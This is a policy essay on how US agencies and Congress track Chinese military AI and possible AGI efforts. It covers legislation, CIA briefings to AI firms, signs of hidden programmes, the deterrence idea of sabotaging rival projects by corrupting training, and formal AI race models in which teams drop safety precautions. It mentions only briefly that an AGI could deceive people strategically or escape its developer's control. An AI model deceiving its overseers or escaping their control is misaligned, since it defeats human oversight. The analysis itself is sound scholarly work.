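One of Banks's questions, how well the Pentagon can predict a Chinese model's capabilities before its release, would make a good test of trajectory work. Analysts could write down the score they expect from DeepSeek's next model and compare it with the actual score. After five or six releases, they would know how far to trust their forecasts.

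### Harrigan's catalogue of Chinese programmes

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed giving the chief digital and AI officer a team, or "analytical cell", to monitor China and other adversaries continuously. Nearly all of the cell's work would concern particular capabilities. Every year it would write a classified assessment of these countries' military AI, covering autonomous weapons, command systems, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It would also look for weaknesses in those systems that American forces could exploit, and recommend countermeasures.

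The cell would also keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, the important people in them, their links to institutions, their suppliers, and "assessed capability timelines". These records suit both kinds of tracking. An entry for Heron might name its chief engineer, the institute that developed it and the factory that makes its microphones, then give 2031 as the year it will cover the whole strait. An agency can confirm the engineer and the factory, but the year is a forecast, and in a database it can easily look as certain as the engineer's name. A range of years with a level of confidence would be safer, but the amendment doesn't require one.

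Harrigan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields, including cyber attack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The Pentagon would divide AGI into tiers based on abilities such as designing biological weapons, deceiving people strategically, or doing the research needed to build stronger AI. The tiers would guide what intelligence agencies collect, what the Pentagon requires in the products it buys, and national strategy.

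Suppose one tier meant a model that can break into a defended military network without human help. Agencies would look for signs that a Chinese company had built such a model, and the office buying the Pentagon's next network would require that network to withstand an attack by one. The tier would work much like a critical intelligence parameter, but for a general-purpose model instead of a missile or radar. If the Chinese company released its model for anyone to download, agencies could check whether it had reached the tier more easily than they could check Heron's range, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 showed.

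A badly chosen tier would misdirect both intelligence work and military purchasing, because both would use the same definition. If the Pentagon had based a tier on inferences per second in 1983, its purchasing offices might have spent the decade trying to match Japan's Fifth Generation computers.

The amendment's most direct link between intelligence and spending is a classified research programme on countermeasures to adversaries' AI. The chief digital and AI officer would run it with the Pentagon's research chief and DARPA. The amendment specifies no amount, and Congress would have to fund the programme separately. Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to consider a centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI. That would probably cost far more than the countermeasures, and the argument for it would depend heavily on how close China seemed to be to developing AGI itself.

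| | Section 1535 | Harrigan's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Committee of senior officials, without its own staff | Specialist cell under the chief digital and AI officer |
| Mainly trajectory-based | Adversaries' possible technology, operations and doctrine; any pursuit of AGI | Progress towards AGI; capability timelines |
| Mainly capability-specific | Threats from adversaries' advanced AI and defences against them | Yearly assessments of military AI; weaknesses to exploit |
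| Link to spending | Members who control budgets; goals for the Pentagon's own use of AI | Tiers that guide procurement; countermeasures research |
| Reports | One, partly public, due 31 January 2027 | Yearly, with secret assessments |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | None |

### What became of the amendment

Harrigan drafted his proposal on 16 June 2026, two days before the deadline given in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). He had already secured five amendments to the bill earlier that month, including a ban on Chinese optical fibre in defence networks, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*. The full House passed its version of the bill in July.

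The bill changed again in negotiations with the Senate. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has no section with Harrigan's heading in the title on research, where he wanted the amendment to go. Congress put many of the previous year's AI provisions in a different title, so parts of his idea could still be elsewhere in the bill. But the amendment looks unlikely to become law this year as he wrote it.

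The House did adopt a much smaller request. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists an amendment by Vern Buchanan of Florida that requires a report on AI-powered attacks, scams and fraud against American military bases and personnel. The report should evaluate how foreign adversaries use AI for surveillance and targeting. These are specific capabilities, and an agency could do a fair amount of the work by studying past incidents.

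### The intelligence acts and the threat assessment

Congress also passes an intelligence authorisation act, which sets rules for the spy agencies and has lately been part of the defence act. The AI sections of the act for 2026 mostly concern America's own AI. According to Kraus, agencies must share useful systems, test them and track how well they work. The National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

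Another section effectively bans DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, and the defence act bans all of the company's models across the Pentagon. These bans may keep an unsafe product off important networks, but they don't help analysts predict what Chinese developers will release next.

The intelligence act for 2027 is Division F of the December bill. Neither it nor the rest of the bill was final when the House and Senate released their versions on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some points.

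The agencies give Congress their own view in an annual threat assessment. The March 2026 edition calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment says China is adopting AI on a large scale, helped by its many engineers, large datasets, government money and foreign partnerships. These inputs are the usual material of trajectory-based intelligence, and they show that China is trying hard but not whether any Chinese weapon works.

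Earlier editions gave AI less space. In 2024 the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and warned about fake content and surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2025 they wrote that China wanted to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and noted Russia's use of AI against drones. In 2026 they reported that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but dropped any meaningful discussion of its use in disinformation and election interference, which had received a lot of attention in 2024.

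The threat had not obviously shrunk. That same week Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Defense One links the omission to the Trump administration's wider retreat from work against misinformation. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that analysts who judge a programme's overall trajectory can drop a subject because their own government has lost interest in it. PLA offices sought deepfake tools in 2023 and 2024, so an analyst who followed procurement notices would have had a reason to keep the subject in.

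Britain has published a forecast that is easier to check. In May 2025, its National Cyber Security Centre assessed how AI would change cyber threats up to 2027 and judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely in that period. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to say whether it was right. The forecast can't replace the American work, though, because it covers attackers in general, not China's programme.

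### Closing the Office of Net Assessment

While Congress was asking for more long-term analysis, the Pentagon closed the office best known for it, Andrew Marshall's old Office of Net Assessment. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the closure and the reassignment of the office's civilian staff in March 2025. Critics in Congress had long complained that the office spent money on studies of doubtful value. Hegseth's order also called for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities, so the closure did not necessarily mean abandoning its method.

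Section 1535 came nine months later and covers some of the same work, at least for AI. But the steering committee is a poor substitute for Marshall's office. Marshall ran it for more than forty years, long enough to see whether some of his judgements were right. The committee has less than two years, and its members have other full-time jobs. They also manage the American programmes that a net assessment would have to judge, and a vice chief of staff has little reason to tell the deputy secretary that his own service is behind.

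### The CIA briefs the companies

On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some of its top-secret intelligence on China's AI work. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as saying that the briefings are meant to help American companies keep their lead. An official told the Post that Congress had been informed of the briefings, though Congress is not known to have ordered them.

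TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that one current and two former officials confirmed the briefing programme, and that a former official said the CIA had created a new unit for it. Officials said Meta and xAI were also briefed. The Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was, and the CIA declined to comment.

American agencies have traditionally refused to collect foreign companies' secrets to benefit American ones. President Obama put a ban in writing in 2014, and President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated the principle. The CIA would not explain how the briefings fit that order. The agency did something somewhat similar during the Cold War, when it stole Soviet weapons plans and passed them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But those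 contractors were building weapons for the government, whereas an AI company can use what it learns in a product it sells to everyone.

The briefings give intelligence agencies a new way to influence research priorities. A threat report normally has to go through a programme office and a budget before it changes what anyone builds, but an AI company can act on a briefing the next day. If its managers hear that a Chinese rival is close to a breakthrough, they may move researchers to the same problem or shorten their safety tests. They may feel able to take longer if they hear that the rival is stuck. Outsiders can't tell which message the CIA is delivering, and a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to repeat only the alarming parts.

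Beijing objected the next day. *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who accused American intelligence of blurring the boundary between security and competition. She said stealing commercial secrets undermined fair competition and China would protect its companies and its right to develop. The News International's *China breaks silence on report of CIA help for US AI firms* (2026) gives much the same account.

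Mao went further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that the CIA handed over a Chinese company's trade secrets. American officials have also for years accused Chinese spies of doing this. Still, the complaint shows how tracking a rival can become part of the security dilemma. A Chinese official who believes the report has a good reason to treat OpenAI and Google as arms of the American state and to keep Chinese research more secret, and that secrecy would make the next American estimate harder to write.

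### Should one office do both jobs?

Harrigan's cell would have tracked both individual systems and the overall direction of China's programme. The best argument for combining these jobs in one office is that they use much of the same evidence, such as procurement notices. Qualified analysts are also scarce, as Hannas and Chang told the Senate, and dividing them between two offices would leave both understaffed.

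Analysts who work together can also correct each other. Roland Inlow's knowledge of missile construction led him to doubt an inflated forecast, while Team B thought specialists had lost sight of the whole Soviet programme. An office with both technical specialists and analysts who judge a programme's overall direction would have a better chance of catching either mistake, if its director let them argue.

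The first objection is that deadlines for urgent work tend to crowd out forecasts, as happened with the terrorism estimate before 2001. Harrigan's cell would have had to write yearly assessments, maintain a database, review export controls and propose countermeasures, so its forecasts would probably have suffered first.

Money is a bigger problem. The amendment would have put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of assessing Chinese AI, encouraging American forces to use AI, and running secret research to counter the Chinese systems. An alarming assessment would have helped justify spending on the other two activities. The US Air Force had a similar conflict of interest during the missile gap. Officials can skew an assessment without lying, by asking harder questions about a reassuring report than about a frightening one.

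Staffing is also in doubt. The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Harrigan also seems to have had doubts about the chief digital and AI officer, as his amendment demanded a report on that officer's performance, including "specific deficiencies". He wanted at least half of the technical staff working on AGI to have graduate-level training or similar experience, and proposed sending staff to AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. These placements would keep their knowledge current but also expose them to the views of companies that profit from fear of China.

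On balance, the two kinds of analyst should share evidence but sign separate judgements, and neither should report to the official who spends the countermeasures money. The Defense Intelligence Agency could keep the database without starting from nothing, because it already validates threat reports for the largest weapons programmes. Forecasts could come from a rebuilt net assessment office or from the National Intelligence Council, where other agencies can record their dissent. The steering committee could then focus on what to buy. This arrangement would need more people than Harrigan's cell and give the deputy secretary more disagreements to settle, but those disagreements would be in writing.

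## Watching for a rival's attempt at artificial general intelligence

Congress has told the Pentagon's new steering committee to assess any attempt by an adversary to build AGI. A wrong forecast about bombers or submarines usually leads a government to buy the wrong equipment. A mistake about AGI could do far more harm, because some American strategists expect states to sabotage a rival's programme, and one has discussed bombing it. A government would first have to judge whether China is trying to build AGI at all, and specialists disagree about that.

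### What is China trying to build?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. His spending figures support this. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly nine times as much per company per year. Chinese developers, short of chips and capital, compete to make models cheap to run, get them used worldwide, and build them into cars and robots. The drive to make chips without foreign help is the only Chinese effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project.

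Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case, but not independently, because *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in the online AI policy publication Transformer, quotes its central claim as Chan's own. The Transformer article adds evidence from Chinese documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need. The lack of centralisation is better evidence than the wording of the plans, since a government would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme in an economic plan.

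CSET agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society, but argues that the Chinese state is also pursuing AGI by several routes, including the brain-based research that CSET's watchboard covered. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a nationwide move towards another route, "embodied" AI (AI built into robots, drones and vehicles). They regard embodied AI as a critical path to AGI.

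Chan therefore takes the 5,000 humanoid robots that Unitree says it made in 2025 as a sign that China has priorities other than AGI, while Hannas and colleagues see such machines as part of the pursuit of AGI. Which reading is right depends on how AGI will be achieved, which nobody knows. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI has to act in the physical world. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a similar hope for machines that improve themselves by using a body. But according to American Affairs, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

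Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, tried to combine these accounts in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. He considered four ways of interpreting China's approach and concluded that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. His view fits the evidence better than either of the simpler ones, but it is hard to test because almost anything China did next would be consistent with a mix.

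Some of the American alarm has rested on much less evidence. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. When Axios (2025) asked about the idea, commissioner Michael Kuiken replied that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". His reply is an argument for wanting to be first, but not evidence of what Beijing is doing.

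### Inputs and thresholds

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), a Washington group, suggested comparing the two countries' paths to AGI by their current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. Most of the argument over China concerns ambition, which is the hardest of the three to observe. Stokes recommends concentrating on the other two. He wants the US government to develop a way to track "inputs to AGI as well as key performance thresholds" for the most advanced models.

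Tracking the inputs a developer needs to build a model is trajectory-based intelligence. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists several of these inputs, including computing power, chip factories, lithography machines (which print circuits on chips), electricity, capital and elite engineers. Testing for a performance threshold, a level of ability that analysts define in advance, is capability-specific work. Participants in an AGI discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote up thought ordinary benchmarks were poorly suited to this. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect the outcome of a war.

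Tracking both model capabilities and inputs such as chips is useful mainly when they change at different rates. If China's stock of chips doubles while its models improve at the usual rate, its companies are probably just serving more customers. If its models suddenly improve while the known inputs stay flat, analysts have missed something, perhaps a better training method, a copied American model or a data centre.

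*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), another CNAS study, makes a good case for thresholds over rankings. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens American networks even if an American model is better. Remler adds that rankings make Washington complacent when its lead grows and defeatist when the lead shrinks. Remler wants assessments published within 72 hours of a model's release, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

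An agency can only test a model it can obtain, however quick the testing is. A government close to AGI would have strong reasons to keep its best model secret, so thresholds give the least warning about the programme Washington would most want to know about. Analysts have to rely on inputs, spies and indirect signs to find it.

### Signs of a hidden programme

Chips were once the easiest input to follow. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, so an analyst could learn a lot from one American company's sales. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers supplied 41 per cent, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. An analyst would now also have to estimate the output of Chinese factories, the number of smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The resulting count could still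 make an AGI project seem more or less likely than it is. DeepSeek got good results from relatively few chips, and a country that wants AI in every hospital and factory will buy a great many even if it has no AGI project.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and so are their power lines and cooling equipment. The biggest American sites now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. But satellite images can't show whether engineers are using a data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. A government could also spread the training over several ordinary-looking sites, though it would then take longer.

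Fear of attack makes data centres harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the beginning of its war with the United States and Israel. Any government that noticed will consider building its next data centre underground. A buried data centre would look like a secret programme to an American analyst, though its owners may only want to protect it from a similar attack.

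Scientists who stop publishing have given a programme away before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that the Americans must be building a bomb. Chinese researchers publish a great deal, and in 2022 they made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so a sudden silence would stand out. The Hoover paper puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, few enough for an agency to follow them by name. But companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets, and researchers go quiet when they become managers or join a start-up. A careful government could also hide a programme by having its best people keep publishing minor papers.

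Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so analysts would notice if one of them stopped, but this would also be an ambiguous sign. The company might have built something too valuable to share, or it might have decided to charge money. A company that continues to release models may still be holding back a better one, as American companies routinely do for weeks or months.

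If Beijing ordered Alibaba, Tencent and others to hand over their computing power to a single project, that would be a much clearer sign of an attempt at AGI. Customers would lose service, engineers would have to move, and an economic plan like AI+ would not explain it. But analysts waiting for a state takeover would miss a private company that reached AGI by itself.

American intelligence officials have already received one false alarm. In 2017, according to a New Yorker article cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned them about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that his company could keep up. The officials didn't provide the money, and one later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". DARPA had more success in 1983, when it pointed to Japan in much the same way to seek funding.

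### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a plan for keeping the great powers from racing to superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines the term as AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. The three called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

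Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and two conclusions. A longer version makes it easier to see what the argument demands of intelligence agencies:

1. The state that first builds superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Other states understand this and fear for their survival.
3. They can sabotage an AI project fairly easily, by secretly corrupting its training or, if that fails, by destroying its computers or power supply.
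4. They can tell that a state is making a bid for superintelligence while there is still time to stop it.
5. They would rather risk retaliation than let the bid succeed.
6. The leading state knows all this, so it does not make the bid.

Stopping a rival's attempt at superintelligence depends much more on timely detection than Cold War deterrence depended on early warning. A submarine captain could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and nobody could mistake the attack for something else. A state that wants to stop superintelligence has to act before it exists, on evidence that may look like ordinary commercial work. Stokes warns that even the arrival of AGI could be "neither discrete nor observable".

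A defender of the plan can reply that rivals don't need a perfect view. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people and build enormous data centres, and a government that can't be sure of hiding its project may decide not to risk one. This argument works well for American companies, which announce their construction plans to investors, but less well for a state that has designed its project for secrecy. Knowing that a project exists is also much easier than knowing how close it is to success, so a saboteur might act years too early, when the project is still harmless, or a month too late to stop it.

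Critics also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, although Russia has had a strong incentive to try in Ukraine. It adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that are cut off from outside networks. Such computers can sometimes be breached, as when the Stuxnet virus got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a portable drive. Stokes also thinks a state with AGI would still have to find profitable and militarily useful things for it to do, and might sometimes fail.

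The usual answer is that rivals will act on their fears, whether or not they are right. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post in favour of the proposal, argues that they would have reason for fear even if the leader lost control of its AI. The usual answer preserves the prediction of sabotage but makes the plan less appealing, because it implies that frightened governments will sometimes attack needlessly, to stop projects that would never have given anyone dominance.

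A more awkward difficulty for the plan's American supporters is that their own companies are ahead. By the plan's logic, China has the best reason to watch for a rival's attempt today, and the data centres it would sabotage are in places like Texas and Virginia. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that deterrence applies to the United States as well, but a government that adopted the plan because it was worried about China might not.

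### False alarms and missed programmes

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such wars can happen even when both sides would be better off with a deal, because a rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. In 2014 Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro extended this reasoning to cases where a state isn't sure whether its rival is arming. They applied it to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

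A calculation shows how sure a government should be before it responds. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's programme is real and would succeed if left alone, *D* the damage it would then do, *s* the chance that a response stops it, and *W* the loss from responding. The government bears *W* whether or not the alarm is true, and its response prevents *p* × *s* × *D* of damage on average. Responding is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *W* / (*s* × *D*).

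The numbers in this table are invented. They put the damage from a successful rival programme at 100.

| Response | Cost, even if the alarm is false | Damage avoided if the programme is real | Worth doing if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing data centres | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Protecting one's own networks | 2 | 10 | 20% |

With these figures, bombing because of a false alarm causes a needless loss of 30. Failing to bomb a real programme causes a net loss of 20, because bombing would have prevented a loss of 50 while causing one of 30. If bombing meant war with a nuclear power and a loss of 60 instead of 30, it would not be worthwhile even if the programme were certain to be real.

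Suppose analysts initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that China has a hidden programme close to success. Then 40 senior researchers disappear from conferences. The analysts believe this would happen in 80 per cent of cases with a hidden programme and 10 per cent of cases without one. Out of 1,000 cases with the same starting odds, 50 would involve a hidden programme, and researchers would disappear in 40 of those. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be real.

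A second sign of the same quality would raise the figure to 77 per cent, enough to justify bombing on the original numbers, but only if the two signs were independent. Most of the possible signs are not independent. More chips, more electricity and more data centres can all result from a single decision to build. An agency that counts them as three separate warnings will be far too confident. Missing researchers and a new data centre would be a better pair.

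If there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is attempting AGI, covert sabotage looks worthwhile, although seven targets in ten would be innocent. Governments are therefore more likely to act on a false alarm by hacking than by bombing. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Stokes suggests cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If he is wrong and sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting the same war, it is worth doing only when the chance that the rival is attempting AGI is above 40 per cent. The victims would also hide their next project better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, and outsiders discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

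People who fear a missed programme more than a false alarm generally believe that AGI would bring permanent dominance. If the damage from a missed programme is set at 1,000 instead of 100, bombing becomes worthwhile at a probability of just 6 per cent. The threshold falls because of an assumption about future technology that no spy can check, not because anything about China has changed. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warns in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the temptation to strike first may grow as governments come to believe in such an advantage. He calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible.

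American analysts in the 1950s thought it safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it, and overestimating led mostly to building unnecessary missiles. Overestimating a rival's progress towards artificial general intelligence is no longer the cautious choice when the possible responses include attacking another nuclear power.

### What CNAS recommended

Stokes's study came out on 27 August 2026 and drew little notice until an online event a week later. According to a commentary on the Chinese-language site Huaqiao, which cites a Hong Kong newspaper, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI programme. The measures in his study range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, including preventive strikes before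 China has AGI.

The headlines soon went further. Wilkins's said it was "time to consider" strikes. A week later, Collins's (2026) was phrased as an instruction, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the proposal as a hazard and carries a notice that the entry does not represent the organisation's views.

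None of the study's nine recommendations calls for bombing. One is to rehearse, in an exercise, "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI programme. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The others include the tracking system and diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account, quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Journalists had grounds for raising the subject, though, because Stokes treats strikes as something Washington should think through and might one day choose.

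William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. The Chinese-language commentary acknowledged that a think tank's study is not American policy, but said that discussing strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Chinese planners have very probably taken note as well, so an American official who later sees a buried data centre will have to consider that China may have buried it in response to the talk of strikes.

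An exercise is a reasonable recommendation, and RAND already runs something like it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants discuss how to handle an AGI crisis, led by a simulated national security adviser. Officials who have rehearsed are less likely to improvise, and they may learn how little they would know when they had to decide.

Asking agencies what intelligence would justify a strike is riskier, because analysts told to find grounds for an attack tend to find them. A country as large as China will always have missing researchers, new power lines and a company that has stopped releasing models, any of which could be mistaken for signs of a hidden programme. It is still better to set the standard of proof in advance than in a crisis, but the same agencies should also write down what would persuade them that there is no hidden programme,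 and look for that just as hard. The channel for AI talks that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up in May 2026 could help, since Washington could use it to ask about a suspicious building before acting against it.

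## Formal models: does knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

American officials who could inspect every Chinese data centre might find that China was years behind and relax, or that it was weeks behind and start cutting corners on safety. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models are much simpler than any real rivalry, but they let researchers change what the rivals know while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with historical cases.

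Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They found, to their surprise, that knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous. Ten years later, another group changed one assumption and found that knowing a rival's strength can make a race safer.

### Skill, precautions and one winner

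In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

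Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A safety level of 0.8 therefore means a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

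A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, so skill matters more when µ is larger. If µ is 10, the most skilful team usually wins whatever the others do. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions while the strongest keeps its own.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first condition, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI would be. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

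### Two teams with maximum enmity

The arithmetic is easiest with two teams and *e* set to 1. Suppose neither team knows anything and both choose safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by *t*/µ. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains *s* × *t*/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now less safe, so it also loses *t*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* is µ/2, so this is the equilibrium, up to the maximum safety level of 1. With µ at 2, both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With µ at 1, both choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

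If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team takes more precautions because it thinks it is probably ahead, while a weak team accepts more risk. The stronger team still always wins. When µ is 2, the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the average risk is 1/3. When µ is 1, the average risk is 2/3.

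If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it would give up every precaution for any chance of winning. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, and it can take full precautions only if it leads by 1 or more. With µ at 1, the average gap is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. With µ at 2, the gap is smaller than 1 in three races out of four. The average risk in those races is 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

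The general formulas in the 2013 report give the same results. The table shows the average risk of disaster and includes a third spread of capabilities for comparison.

| What the two teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | From 0 to 2 | From 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 9.7% |

Much of the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which involves no spying. Foreign intelligence accounts only for the difference between the bottom two rows, which is zero on average when capabilities range from 0 to 1 and about 8 percentage points when they range from 0 to 2 or 0 to 10.

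### Why a narrow gap does the damage

Individual races vary widely around the averages. These three pairs of teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| The two capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 85% | 80% |

In the top row, two strong teams would each have assumed they were probably well ahead. Once both can see that the gap is only 0.1, the weaker team can win by trimming its precautions slightly, so the leader trims its own, and this continues until the leader has almost none left. In the middle row, open knowledge removes the danger completely, because both teams can see that the weaker one has no chance and the leader has no need to cut its precautions.

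Letting teams know each other's strength does more harm than good on average because it makes close races more dangerous, and close races are common. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, two teams are within 1 point of each other in 19 per cent of races. Teams that know only their own strength take risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, which happens much less often over such a wide range.

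The result also depends on how much the teams mind losing. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when both teams know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own. A follower that minds losing less gives up sooner, so the leader can keep twice as many precautions for the same lead. Armstrong and colleagues noticed this exception and suggested that teams share information when enmity is low and skill counts for little, and otherwise keep it secret. But they still write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is not always true under their own formulas.

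### When the stronger side can lose

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state that leads by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

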